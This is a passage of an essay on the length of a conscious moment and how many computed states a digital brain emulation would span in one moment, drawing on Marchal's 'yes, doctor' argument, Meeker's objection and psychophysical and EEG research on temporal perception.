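# The duration of a conscious moment and the time scale at which a brain could be replaced by a computer

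## The argument that one conscious moment spans many states of a digital brain

A conscious moment is the shortest stretch of physical time that a single experience occupies. Laboratory estimates of its length range from tens of milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to several seconds, depending on the experiment and the kind of moment it measures. The brain events that produce experience are much shorter, with a nerve impulse lasting about a millisecond. This gap bears on a long-standing question in the philosophy of mind, whether a computer could replace a brain without changing the person's experience. A digital computer passes through a sequence of separate states. If it needs a new state for every fraction of a nerve impulse, one moment of experience would seem to correspond to many successive states.

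Philosophers often pose the question as a story in which a doctor offers to replace a patient's fatally diseased brain with a computer. The computer will take in signals from the eyes and ears, go through the same intermediate steps as the brain would have, and send the right signals to the muscles. The doctor can replace the whole brain in one operation or part by part over many months. Friends and family will notice no difference. The question is whether the patient should expect to wake up. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, has built well-known arguments on the gradual version.

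Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on the pattern of causes and effects in a system, whatever its material. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing, distress and a wish for relief. Anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. The view fits well with how computation works. A Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, is a mathematical abstraction, and as the philosopher Paul Schweizer points out, it does not exist in real time or space until some arrangement of matter realises it. Electronic circuits can realise the same machine as a person who follows the instructions by hand, because the two need only share a structure.

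John Searle, the best-known critic of this view, grants that a computer could simulate what a brain does but denies that running the program would be enough for a mind. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form, while thoughts are about things, and Searle holds that no amount of symbol handling is enough to produce thought. His Chinese Room argument of 1980 imagines a man who works through the steps of a program for understanding Chinese and still understands no word of the language. If Searle is right, the patient's replacement brain might behave perfectly without having any experience, and there would be no conscious moment for the machine's states to correspond to. The argument about time scales therefore depends on functionalism or something close to it.

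### "Yes, doctor" and the substitution level

The most relevant version of the story comes from the Belgian researcher Bruno Marchal (2023), who calls the underlying hypothesis Mechanism in *The Amoeba's Secret*. Mechanism holds that no part of the body is exempt from functional replacement. People survive with an artificial heart, and by the same reasoning they could survive with an artificial version of any other part, provided that it copies the original in fine enough detail. Marchal adopts Mechanism as a premise without defending it, and argues from it that physics must ultimately reduce to the psychology of machines. The argument about time scales does not depend on this far more radical claim.

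*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2016) retells Marchal's parable as a series of offers to simulate a patient's brain in increasingly fine detail. The doctor first offers to replace the brain with a computer running an artificial intelligence program, which starts from the synaptic weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons) read from the old brain. A patient who distrusts this can have an emulation of every atom in the brain, with its chemical and electrical properties. A patient who still hesitates can have a quantum mechanical simulation of the elementary particles that make up the atoms. Anyone who agrees to any of these offers accepts computationalism, the thesis that minds are computational processes.

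The substitution level is the level of detail at which a brain's workings must be copied for the person's experience to continue unchanged. Marchal hypothesizes that such a level exists but puts no limit on how detailed it must be, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If neuroscientists showed that synaptic weights leave out something essential, such as the chemistry inside each cell, Marchal could agree and choose a more detailed level. To count against him, they would have to show that no digital copy works at any level, which is much harder.

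The level at which a brain is copied largely determines how long the time step can be, which is the interval of simulated brain time between two successive computed states. The atoms in a molecule vibrate in some tens of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so a program that simulates atoms has to recompute their positions more often than that. A program that represents only neurons and their connections can use a much longer time step.

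### Meeker's objection

Marchal's hypothesis was a regular subject on the Everything List, an email discussion group about the idea that all possible universes exist. Some participants concluded from it that if a person could survive as a digital computer, then each of the computer's discrete states must be an observer moment, a single unit of experience that one can count or put in order.

Brent Meeker, another participant, objected on 8 January 2010. He thought the digital brain would probably need a cycle time of "a billionth of a second or less". Nobody has a different conscious thought every billionth of a second, so he argued that a state of consciousness must correspond to something like a million successive states of the computation. These sets of states can overlap. The run from the first state to the millionth shares nearly all its states with the run that starts one state later,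 so a stream built from overlapping runs need not fall into separate units. Meeker concluded that saying yes to the doctor does not imply discrete observer moments.

With its unstated parts filled in, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A computer that copies a brain at its substitution level has the same experiences as the brain would have had, at the same pace.
2. Such a computer needs a new state for every billionth of a second, or more often.
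3. A single conscious moment lasts far longer than that.
4. What corresponds to an experience in the machine is everything the machine goes through while the experience lasts.
5. Therefore one conscious moment corresponds to a long run of successive machine states.

Meeker needed less than this. He wanted to show that "yes, doctor" does not by itself imply discrete observer moments. For that, it is enough that a digital brain could coherently need a billion states a second, with each experience spread over many of them, whether or not real brains would need so many. But if the argument is read as a positive claim about what a conscious moment is, every premise has to be true.

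Two of the premises are empirical. How often the computer must update its model depends on how fast the relevant brain processes are, and psychologists try to measure how long a conscious moment lasts. Meeker gave no evidence on either point and hardly needed any for the second, since a neuron cannot fire twice within a billionth of a second, let alone take part in two different thoughts. Later figures need more care. For instance, BBC Science Focus' *What is the speed of thought?* reports that people can experience a stimulus lasting as little as 50 milliseconds, but that is the length of the stimulus, which may differ from the length of the experience. A camera flash can last a thousandth of a second and people still see it, so we cannot infer how long an experience lasts from the shortest stimulus that people can see. The arithmetic below uses 50 milliseconds as a round number of roughly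 the right size.

The claim that the copy shares the original's experiences is philosophical, and Searle is not alone in disputing it. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026) would be harder for Marchal to answer than Searle, because it accepts that experience may be purely functional. It argues that two systems can look identical at one level of abstraction but differ at lower levels, and that experience may depend on when and how something is computed as well as on what is computed. Marchal can answer an objection about missing detail by choosing a finer level, but a finer simulation still represents the brain's timing as numbers in a program, while the computer's physical timing depends on how it was engineered. If physical timing matters in its own right, no choice of level is certain to capture it.

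Meeker's argument depends most on an unstated premise about what in the machine corresponds to an experience. The fact that nobody has a *new* thought every billionth of a second does not show that a thought *takes* a million states. A lamp that stays on for an hour is on at every instant of that hour, whereas a tune that lasts a minute takes the whole minute to be that tune. Meeker's conclusion follows if experience is like the tune. If it is like the lamp, each of the million states might be enough for the whole experience, and the million states would repeat the same experience, or produce experiences too similar for anyone to tell apart. Timing a person's reports cannot settle the question, at least not directly, because the person would report one thought, at the same time, in either case.

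A conscious moment may also lack edges sharp enough for anyone to count the states inside it. The philosopher Dennett and the neuropsychologist Kinsbourne criticise the idea of a "Cartesian Theater", a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer. Without such a place, there is no point that a signal must reach to become conscious, and so perhaps no exact time at which an experience begins. This does little harm to Meeker's argument if the edges are only blurred, because the count of roughly 50 million states becomes approximate but remains large. The problem is more serious if there is no fact about when an experience happens on the scale of milliseconds. In that case, "everything the machine goes through while the experience lasts" does not pick out a definite stretch of the machine's activity, and a defender of the argument has to find another way of matching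 experiences to states.

### Moment, time step and clock cycle

Meeker's figure of a million cycles per conscious moment is too low, given his other figures. A million cycles of a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) each last one millisecond in total, about the length of a nerve impulse, and hardly anyone thinks a conscious moment is that short. A moment of 50 milliseconds would contain 50 million such cycles, or more if each cycle were shorter than a nanosecond. Correcting the error therefore strengthens his argument that one conscious moment spans many states of a digital brain.

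The phrase "cycle time" is a more serious problem because it can mean either the time step, an interval of simulated brain time, or the clock cycle, the interval of physical time between two basic operations of the computer. Meeker's figure looks like an ordinary hardware speed, since a one-gigahertz processor has a clock cycle of one nanosecond. But his claim that the digital brain "would have to" run this fast sounds like a claim about how much detail a copy needs.

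Let D be the length of a conscious moment in an ordinary brain, Δt the time step, τ the clock cycle, and s the number of seconds the computer takes to simulate one second of brain activity. Then:

- computed brain states per moment = D / Δt
- clock cycles per moment = s × D / τ
- clock cycles per time step = s × Δt / τ

The doctor's patient has a living body to run, so the computer must keep pace with it and s equals 1. Take a time step of a tenth of a millisecond, chosen only for illustration:

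| Duration | What settles it | Example | Number in one 50-millisecond moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious moment | The person's experience | 50 milliseconds | 1 |
| Time step | The detail the copy needs | 0.1 millisecond | 500 |
| Clock cycle | The design of the computer | 1 nanosecond | 50,000,000 |

So the same digital brain passes through 500 states during one conscious moment if one counts time steps, or 50 million if one counts clock cycles. Most of the clock cycles are intermediate steps in calculating the brain's next state. In this example, the computer spends 100,000 cycles on each time step, fetching numbers, adding them and storing the results. Halfway through a time step, some of the model's neurons have their new values and others still have their old ones, so the contents of the memory need not describe the brain at any one time.

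The clock speed can also change enormously while the emulation stays the same. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. A single processor that updated one synapse per cycle would need a billion billion cycles a second to update them all every tenth of a millisecond, which is a billion times faster than a gigahertz chip. If each neuron instead had its own small processor handling about a thousand synapses, each processor would need only ten million cycles a second, or one every 100 nanoseconds. Both machines would compute the same 500 brain states in 50 milliseconds. Replacing one with the other would change nothing that Marchal's hypothesis counts as relevant to the patient. Standish makes the same point about software. Programmers can write one program in different languages, and the machine will then execute different instructions and use its registers (the small stores that hold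 the numbers it is working on) quite differently, yet a computationalist expects the identical experience from each version.

A fast clock therefore proves nothing about the substitution level, which concerns what the copy must represent and how often it must update it, that is, its time step. On the argument's functionalist premise, the states that could matter to experience are the computed states of the brain, and a conscious moment may contain only hundreds of these. But the conclusion does not depend on nanosecond states, because any time step well below the length of the moment will spread the moment over several states. A time step of one millisecond would still give 50.

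Justifying a time step as short as Meeker's would require a different kind of evidence. It would have to show that some process in the brain changes within a billionth of a second, and that the change affects what the person experiences, or at least what the neurons do next.

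## Where the estimate of tens of milliseconds comes from

Nobody can time another person's experience directly, so psychologists who study short intervals present events whose timing they control, such as clicks or flashes, and ask people whether there was one or two, or which came first. They shorten the interval between the events until the answers become unreliable, and the interval at which this happens is the threshold. The 50 milliseconds in the arithmetic above is typical of thresholds for vision. Across all the senses and tasks, thresholds range from about 2 milliseconds to more than 100, partly because the senses differ in speed and partly because the tasks differ.

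A threshold is also a point chosen on a gradual rise in accuracy. Someone guessing which of two events came first will be right half the time, and the score climbs gradually as the interval between them grows. Experimenters often define the threshold as the interval at which people are right on 75% of trials. At that interval, a person might know the order on half the trials and guess on the rest.

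### One event or two

The Austrian physiologist Sigmund Exner published some of the earliest measurements in 1875. William James reports in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that Exner could hear two clicks as separate when they were only 2 milliseconds apart. But when two sparks appeared side by side at the centre of his vision, he could tell that one came after the other only if they were at least 44 milliseconds apart.

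Later measurements give the same ranking of the senses. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) gives 1 to 3 milliseconds for two clicks, about 10 for two taps on the skin and about 25 for two flashes. Part of the difference arises in the sense organs, since the ear and skin turn movement directly into electrical signals while the eye depends on a slower chemical reaction to light. The figure for flashes also varies between studies. *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception* (Samaha and Romei, 2024) puts it at 40 to 60 milliseconds for adults.

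Exner could separate two clicks 2 milliseconds apart, but he needed 64 milliseconds when one click went to each ear. Two clicks that reach the same ear blend into a sound whose character changes with the gap between them, and Exner noticed that a pair too close to separate sounded like one louder snap. A listener can therefore detect a difference in timing from the character of the sound, without hearing one click and then another. So these results don't establish that hearing has moments of 2 milliseconds while vision has moments of 25 or more.

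Similarly, the visual system registers the timing of two events at intervals far too short for a person to see two events. When Exner placed his sparks so close together that their glare overlapped, he saw a single moving spark, and he could still tell its direction when the sparks fired 15 milliseconds apart. Herzog and colleagues point out that people can see apparent motion between stimuli only 3 milliseconds apart.

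Long trains of stimuli give different figures. A flickering light looks steady, and a fluttering sound becomes smooth, when the gap between pulses shrinks to around 16 milliseconds. Leslie Smith, in *Perceptual time, perceptual reality, and general intelligence*, says that repeated sounds fuse into a tone at about 18 pulses a second, or one every 55 milliseconds. The two figures for sound need not conflict, because a sound can begin to have a pitch while the listener still hears some flutter in it.

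### Which came first

People can often tell that two events occurred without knowing which came first. In 1961 Ira Hirsh and Carl Sherrick measured how far apart two stimuli must be for an observer to get the order right on 75% of trials. They found a gap of about 20 milliseconds for lights, sounds and touches, and about the same when the two stimuli came through different senses. Herzog and colleagues give a range of 20 to 50 milliseconds for later experiments within one sense and a similar figure across senses.

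People can hear two clicks as separate when the gap between them is about a tenth of what they need to see two flashes as separate, but they need roughly the same gap in both cases to tell which came first. Ernst Pöppel, a German psychologist, took this similarity as evidence for a central timing mechanism that all the senses share. He proposed that the brain handles events in units of about 30 to 40 milliseconds, and that it can put two events in order only if they fall into different units.

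Reaction times seemed to support him. If the brain could start a response only at the end of a unit, people's responses to a signal would cluster at regular intervals instead of spreading out smoothly. Several experiments have found this pattern. It is evidence of a rhythm somewhere between the signal and the response, but people can respond to a signal before they are conscious of it, so the rhythm may not be part of conscious experience.

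There is also evidence against a shared clock. People get better at order judgements with practice, and if one mechanism served every sense, practice with sounds should help with lights. Herzog and colleagues cite a study in which the learning did not transfer between the senses. The thresholds may also vary more between senses than Hirsh and Sherrick found. Exner's figures for pairs of senses ranged from 53 milliseconds, for a touch followed by a light, to 160 milliseconds, for a light followed by a sound. In a mailing-list post comparing vision and hearing, Charles Watson recalled a 1978 dissertation in which thresholds were always worse when one of the stimuli was visual. His recollection is weak evidence by itself, but it fits with the slow start of visual signals in the eye.

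### Stroud's moment and Efron's minimum

In 1956 the psychologist John Stroud proposed a longer unit, a "psychological moment" of about 100 milliseconds. In his account, a person experiences no order among events within the same moment. His proposal is an early version of discrete perception, the hypothesis that experience comes in successive units rather than as a continuous flow.

Counting tasks give some reason to think that a unit might be longer than the threshold for telling two clicks apart. In the nineteenth century, the psychologist G. Stanley Hall played people short runs of clicks and found that they undercounted them. In James's account, even when clicks were spaced widely enough that two were easy to tell apart, listeners often confidently heard three or four as two or three. If each distinguishable click had its own moment, listeners should have had no trouble counting a third.

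Even if Stroud was right, the threshold for telling two flashes apart would not equal the length of a moment. Suppose that moments of length T follow each other without gaps, and that two very brief flashes separated by a shorter interval g arrive at random. A boundary between moments will fall between the flashes on a fraction g/T of trials. If the observer knows the order on those trials and guesses on all the others, then:

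share correct = g/T + ½(1 − g/T) = ½ + g/(2T)

The share of correct order judgments reaches 75% when the gap between the flashes, g, is half the length of a moment, T. An order threshold of 20 milliseconds would therefore imply moments of 40 milliseconds, close to Pöppel's figure. If observers see two flashes only when a boundary separates them, they will report two on half the trials when g is half of T. A two-flash threshold of 50 milliseconds would then imply moments of 100 milliseconds, as Stroud thought. But both calculations apply to vision, and one series of visual moments cannot have both lengths. For Exner's clicks, the moments would have to be 4 milliseconds or shorter. A defender of the hypothesis can give each task its own clock, but then has no particular reason to choose one of them as the clock that divides experience.

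In work published in 1970, the neurologist Robert Efron tried to measure more directly how long a percept (what a person sees or hears on one occasion) lasts. He had people line up a brief marker with the moment when a light or sound seemed to begin, and then with the moment when it seemed to end. The time between the two settings was the apparent length of the percept. Shortening the stimulus shortened the percept only down to a certain point. Efron concluded that percepts have a minimum duration on the order of a tenth of a second.

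Of all these methods, Efron's comes closest to the question of how long a conscious moment lasts.

| Method | Sense | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing two clicks as two | Hearing | 1–3 ms | Detection of a gap, perhaps from the character of the sound |
| Seeing apparent motion between two stimuli | Vision | 3 ms | Sensitivity of motion processing to timing |
| Feeling two taps as two | Touch | About 10 ms | Detection of a gap |
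| Flicker or flutter that becomes smooth | Vision, hearing | About 16 ms between pulses | Ability to follow a repeating signal |
| Seeing two flashes as two | Vision | 25–60 ms | Detection of a gap |
| Saying which event came first | Within and across senses | 20–50 ms | Knowledge of order |
| Pöppel's unit | All | 30–40 ms | An inferred step in the brain's processing |
| Stroud's moment | All | About 100 ms | An inferred unit of experience |
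| Efron's markers | Vision, hearing | Of the order of 100 ms | Apparent time between the start and end of a percept |

### Brain rhythms as a clock

If experience comes in units, the usual candidates for what sets their length are rhythms in the brain's electrical activity, which researchers record with electrodes on the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). Gamma rhythms run at 30 to 80 cycles a second. At 40 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, close to Pöppel's unit. The alpha rhythm, strongest at the back of the head, runs at 8 to 13 cycles a second, so each cycle lasts about 100 milliseconds, like Stroud's moment. During each cycle, groups of neurons become more and then less responsive. According to this hypothesis, the brain combines two stimuli that fall within the same cycle and keeps them apart if they fall in different ones.

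*A temporal access code to consciousness?* (Dresp-Langley, 2017) describes a well-known model in which John Lisman and his colleagues assigned each item in working memory to one gamma cycle, with about seven gamma cycles inside a slower theta cycle. They used the model to explain why people take about 38 milliseconds longer to search a memorised list for every item added to it. This is a plausible account of how fast the brain can work through a list, but someone searching a list need not experience each item separately.

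The alpha hypothesis makes a prediction that is easier to test. People differ in the speed of their alpha rhythm, and those with faster rhythms, and so shorter cycles, should be able to separate flashes that are closer together. In 1967 Alfred Kristofferson tested whether people could tell that a light and a sound had ended at different times. The length of a person's alpha cycle correlated with the threshold at 0.64 in eight people and at 0.74 in a further thirteen. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one could predict either number perfectly from the other, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.)

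Samaha and Postle (2015) revived the idea with an experiment reported in *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*. They showed people either a single flash or two 40-millisecond flashes separated by a gap of 10 to 50 milliseconds. Each single flash lasted as long as one of the two-flash events, gap included, so that people couldn't use total duration to judge whether they had seen one flash or two. They tested 23 people and analysed the results of 20, excluding three who performed near chance at every gap.

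People with faster alpha rhythms had lower thresholds. The correlation was about −0.5 when Samaha and Postle measured alpha with the eyes closed, and −0.6 just before the flashes. Tired participants did much worse at the task, but the correlation remained after allowing for age and fatigue. Neighbouring rhythms showed no such correlation.

Samaha and Postle suggest that the two flashes are more likely to look like one if they fall within the same alpha cycle. In their example, a pair with a gap of 30 milliseconds fits within one person's cycle of 110 milliseconds but not within another's cycle of 85. However, the pair lasts 110 milliseconds from start to finish, so it fits the longer cycle only if the first flash begins exactly when the cycle does. Otherwise it spills into the next cycle for both people. Samaha and Postle also found that the same person's alpha ran slightly faster before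 correct answers than before wrong ones, but only by a few hundredths of a cycle per second, which shortens a cycle by less than a millisecond. They suspect that scalp recordings understate the true change, because the recordings mix signals from the relevant neurons with those from many others. They may be right, but the measured change is far too small to move many flashes from one cycle into the next.

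The experiment also could not show what happened to the second flash when people saw only one. The brain might have fused the two, or it might have missed one because it arrived at an unfavourable point in the cycle. In that case, the experiment would be evidence about when vision is sensitive, and explaining the result would not require a unit that holds both flashes.

Buergers and Noppeney (2022), in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding*, found no such link. Over several days, they showed 20 people one or two flashes with no sound, one sound or two. Their analysis separated sensitivity, the ability to tell one flash from two, from bias, a general tendency to answer "one" or "two". Alpha frequency predicted neither, whether compared between people or from trial to trial in the same person.

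Samaha and Romei replied with a meta-analysis, which pooled 27 experiments that correlated people's alpha frequency with the timing of their visual or audiovisual perception. All 27 correlations were in the predicted direction, and the combined correlation was 0.46. When they counted every correlation separately, which gave great weight to the many null results from Buergers and Noppeney, the estimate fell to 0.31. They also calculated that a study would need at least 33 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a correlation at the upper end of their estimated range, and at least 65 for one at the lower end. The 2015 and 2022 studies each had 20 people, which is too few for either.

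The pooled result is good evidence for some relationship, but Samaha and Romei are not neutral judges, since each had published one of the best-known positive findings. They also did not keep a full record of the studies they screened. Even at face value, a correlation of 0.46 means that alpha frequency accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people, which leaves a lot of room for other influences on the threshold. One of the experiments they review is hard to reconcile with a simple alpha clock. A single beep can make two flashes look like one, and people's susceptibility to this illusion correlated with the speed of their beta rhythm (15 to 30 cycles a second) but not with alpha.

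Some of the disagreement may come from noisy measurements. Deodato and Melcher replicated the two-flash correlation, but found that it no longer held when they included people whose answers varied a lot from trial to trial. A critical review, *Alpha oscillations and temporal binding windows in perception* (2024), attributes the disagreement to experimental designs that allow several interpretations and to wide variation in how researchers analyse the recordings. This variation is a serious problem because, with many electrodes and several ways to define a person's alpha frequency, two teams can reach different conclusions from similar data.

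Changing people's alpha rhythm is a stronger test than comparing people whose rhythms differ. Ronconi, Busch and Melcher (2018), in *Alpha-band sensory entrainment alters the duration of temporal windows in visual perception*, used rhythmic lights and sounds to push people's alpha activity two cycles a second above or below its usual rate. Afterwards, people's accuracy rose and fell faster if their alpha activity had been sped up, and more slowly if it had been slowed down. But in a similar experiment, reported in *The Role of Oscillatory Phase in Determining the Temporal Organization of Perception*, the faster rhythm did not reliably make people better at separating flashes, and in one comparison the trend was slightly in the opposite direction.

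The newest results mostly support a link with alpha, though not necessarily one that involves separate moments. In *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception* (2026), people judged whether a sight and a touch were simultaneous, and whether a body part they saw felt like their own. People with faster alpha tolerated less delay between the senses. Weak alternating currents through the scalp, set to speed alpha up or slow it down, changed this tolerance in the expected direction. The best of the mathematical models compared in the study treated faster alpha as reducing people's uncertainty about the delay. This explanation doesn't require separate moments, because a person with a less noisy sense of timing will distinguish closer events even if experience is continuous.

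Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, extended the link to judgements of how long something lasts. Their 55 participants judged durations from 100 to 1,200 milliseconds, most of them much longer than an alpha cycle. This fits better with alpha as a marker of precise timing in general than with the idea that it only determines which events share a moment. However, *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* (2025) reports no sign that alpha speed explains why people misjudge the position of moving objects, though it treats the two-flash correlation as well replicated.

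### From resolution to duration

Even if the alpha hypothesis is correct and every threshold in the table is accurate, the thresholds measure temporal resolution, the smallest interval between two events that a person can detect or put in order. Being able to distinguish two events 20 milliseconds apart does not mean having an experience that lasts 20 milliseconds.

One of Hirsh's own experiments illustrates the difference. According to the audiologist Frank Musiek, writing for Hearing Health Matters, Hirsh played a high tone and a low tone that each lasted 500 milliseconds and started at slightly different times. Listeners needed a lead of only about 17 milliseconds to say which had started first. Their experience of the tones presumably lasted about half a second, and the task doesn't require a separate experience of the 17 milliseconds between the two starts.

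James had a more general reason to expect this. He thought that we "seem to feel the interval of time as a whole", with both ends inside it, rather than feeling one event, then the other, and working out afterwards that time has passed. If he is right, an experience of A before B has to include both A and B, and separate experiences of A and B would not add up to it. In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) similarly treat the shortest instant a person can resolve, which they put at a few tens of milliseconds, as one part of a longer present that may last up to three seconds.

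Herzog and colleagues suggest that fine resolution and slow experience could go together if the brain analyses timing unconsciously and almost continuously, and the result reaches consciousness as a label, as colour does. The experience of a 50-millisecond flash need not itself last 50 milliseconds. They compare the process to a digital watch, which counts the rapid vibrations of a quartz crystal but changes its display only once a minute. This would also explain how people can see motion from a 3-millisecond difference without having 3-millisecond experiences, since a motion detector can work out the direction from the difference and pass on only the direction.

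If two discs shown 40 milliseconds apart look simultaneous, it also doesn't follow that the experience of them lasts at least 40 milliseconds. Signals persist for a while in the early stages of vision, so the signals from the two discs could merge there, long before anything becomes conscious. The resulting experience could be shorter than 40 milliseconds or much longer.

Efron's method is less exposed to this objection because it asks about the start and end of one percept. But his observers were judging when the percept seemed to begin and end relative to a marker, and the brain needs time to process both the stimulus and the marker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness* puts the delay between a stimulus and the resulting experience at 60 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the person, the sense and the task. A constant delay would cancel out when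 one subtracts the start from the end, but if the delay is longer for endings than for beginnings, a brief percept will seem to last longer than it does. And if Herzog and colleagues are right that duration is a label the brain attaches to a percept, Efron's method measures that label rather than how long the percept lasts.

The shortest thresholds would pose the biggest problem for the argument about digital brains if they measured the length of a conscious moment. A moment of 2 milliseconds, Exner's figure, would contain only 20 time steps of a tenth of a millisecond, or two steps of one millisecond. But Exner's figure is the length of a gap he could hear, which is no reason to think a conscious moment is that short. The figure of 50 milliseconds is no better supported as a duration, because it also comes from tasks that measure resolution. A firmer lower limit has to come from evidence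 about how long the brain takes to form an experience, or how much time a single experience covers.

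## Longer estimates and the dispute over discrete perception

Efron concluded that a percept lasts at least about a tenth of a second. Other experiments suggest that a percept can take several times as long to settle, because something that happens after a stimulus can change how people experience it. Psychologists call this postdiction. In the colour phi illusion, which Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau described in 1976, a disc flashes on a screen, and soon afterwards a disc of another colour flashes a short distance away. Observers see a single disc move across the gap and change colour about halfway. They cannot know which way the disc will seem to move or what colour it will become until the second one appears, so what they report about the halfway point must depend on the later flash.

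Herzog and colleagues give a similar example from touch. Quick taps at the wrist and then near the elbow feel like a series of hops along the arm, including at places that nobody touched.

Many postdictive effects reach back only 100 to 150 milliseconds. The philosopher Matthias Michel (2020) does not find these surprising, because visual signals take 50 or 60 milliseconds to travel from the retina to the visual cortex, and the brain needs some time to process them. The effects that matter most for the length of a conscious moment reach back much further.

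### Fused lines and magnetic pulses

If a green disc replaces a red one quickly enough, people see one yellow disc. Something similar happens with verniers, which are pairs of upright line segments, one above the other, with the lower segment slightly to the left or right. When a vernier with a leftward shift immediately follows one with a rightward shift, people see one almost straight vernier. *Invisibility and interpretation* (Herzog, Hermens and Öğmen, 2014) reports that even observers who knew about the two verniers could say which one had the rightward shift only about 52% of the time.

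When the experimenters replaced the later vernier with a row of 25, observers could see the earlier one and judge its direction almost as well as when it appeared alone, so vision is not simply too slow to separate the two. Herzog and colleagues think the row forms an object of its own, so the brain no longer merges the earlier vernier with it. The result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which two events fuse because they fall into the same fixed slot of time, since the interval was the same in both displays.

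Scharnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Long-lasting modulation of feature integration by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, measured how long this fusion takes. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil near the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex below. As Herzog and colleagues describe the experiment, each vernier lasted 30 milliseconds, and the experimenters adjusted the shifts until observers' answers matched the earlier vernier on half the trials and the later one on the other half. They then applied pulses over the visual cortex. A pulse within about the first 120 milliseconds made the later vernier dominate, while a pulse between 120 and 420 milliseconds made the earlier one dominate.

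If the brain had already blended the two shifts, a pulse could have weakened or scrambled the blend, but the answers would have stayed evenly split. A pulse can favour one vernier only if the brain still keeps the two apart. Separate traces of the verniers therefore survive for about 420 milliseconds, seven times as long as the display. *Long-lasting visual integration of form, motion, and color* describes similar results for coloured discs and moving stimuli, with masks of light instead of magnetic pulses.

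Herzog and his colleagues infer that nobody can be conscious of the fused vernier until about 400 milliseconds after the display begins. *Time Slices* also calls this figure a lower bound on the duration of a percept, although it accepts that the experiment cannot measure duration directly. But 400 milliseconds is at most the delay before the percept, and the percept itself could last much less time.

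### A window with edges

Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, studied fusion over a longer display. Their method, sequential metacontrast, starts with one line at the centre of the screen. A pair of lines then appears about every 40 milliseconds, one on each side of the centre and each pair further out than the last, so that two streams of lines seem to spread outwards. The later lines make the central one invisible. But if the central line has a vernier shift, observers see that shift in the moving stream, even when every line in the stream is straight.

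When a line in the stream had the opposite shift, the two shifts cancelled out and observers could only guess. With 290 milliseconds between the shifts, none of the ten observers could report the central one, even after the experimenters had explained the display and asked them to report only that shift. With 450 milliseconds between them, about half could. At 570 milliseconds, the shifts no longer merged, and observers who did not know the design reported the later one.

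These results indicate a long integration window, the period over which the brain combines signals into one percept, but the window need not have sharp edges. If the brain kept a running average in which old information gradually faded, it would also merge shifts that were close together and separate those far apart. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues therefore put three shifts in one display, one in the central line, an opposite one at 330 milliseconds and a third at 490. If the brain kept a running average, the second shift should merge more strongly with the third, only 160 milliseconds later, than with the first. Instead it merged with the first, and observers could report the third separately.

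In another version, the central line was straight and only the shifts at 330 and 490 milliseconds remained. Observers could report both, which suggests that the window starts when the display begins rather than at the first shift. In a longer display, three shifts before 450 milliseconds merged with one another, as did three shifts after that point.

This is better evidence for discrete perception than a correlation between alpha rhythms and thresholds, because the experiment tests for the boundary itself. But the brain could combine one feature in separate windows without dividing experience in the same way. Observers also see lines spreading outwards, and these results don't imply that they see the movement only when the window closes. The brain might pool the shifts over 450 milliseconds while continuously updating where the lines are.

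Later work makes the windows look less like the frames of a film. According to *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration*, how long the brain keeps merging features depends on how much it has to process, not on the strength of the stimulus evidence. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, found that showing a ring during the stream did not close the window. A gap in the stream did stop shifts from merging, but the window apparently stayed open. This complicates the earlier test, because two shifts that stay separate may still have fallen within the same window.

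### A percept delivered all at once

In *Time Slices*, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski had already proposed a two-stage model in which timing reaches consciousness as a label. During the first stage, which is unconscious and can last up to 400 milliseconds, separate detectors work out the colour, orientation, movement and timing of each object. All the results then become conscious together, perhaps several hundred milliseconds after the object has gone. Herzog and colleagues compare the percept to a person's description of a holiday, which may mention three days in Tuscany and four in Venice but takes only a few seconds to give.

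The unconscious stage has to be precise, and one experiment gives evidence that it is. Three verniers followed one another so quickly that observers saw them as one. Doubling the middle one's brightness changed what they saw in the same way as lengthening it from 5 to 10 milliseconds. The brain had therefore registered a 5-millisecond difference in a stimulus that observers could not see separately.

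Herzog and colleagues suggest that a percept occurs when the brain's activity reaches an attractor, a pattern into which a network tends to settle, rather than at regular intervals. The activity takes longer to settle for difficult scenes than for easy ones. In *All in Good Time*, Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) defend the model with further examples of long postdiction, and a review of that paper in Inference (2022) gives the time between updates as up to half a second.

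The model conflicts with local theories of consciousness, which hold that a person is conscious of a feature once the brain's sensory areas represent and process it adequately, given some background conditions. In *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, Michel and Doerig use long postdiction to argue against these theories. If Herzog is right about the verniers, the visual cortex represents each shift accurately for hundreds of milliseconds, but the observer never sees either shift.

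The model leaves open how long a percept lasts, which is what matters most for the argument about digital brains. Once formed, a percept might persist until the next one replaces it, or it might exist for only an instant, with no experience until the next. Herzog and colleagues say that experiments cannot decide between these possibilities, because people can report the labels a percept carries but not how long the percept lasted. The 400 milliseconds of analysis cannot be used as the duration, because according to the model that stage is unconscious and so is not part of what the brain, or a computer in its place, goes through *while* the experience lasts. A conscious moment could therefore last several hundred milliseconds if percepts persist, or be shorter than any of the thresholds for telling two flashes apart if they are instantaneous.

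### The case for continuous perception

Postdiction shows that experience is delayed or that the brain revises it, but neither requires experience to consist of separate percepts. A television station with a half-second delay still broadcasts continuously, and an editor can use the delay to correct a picture based on what comes next.
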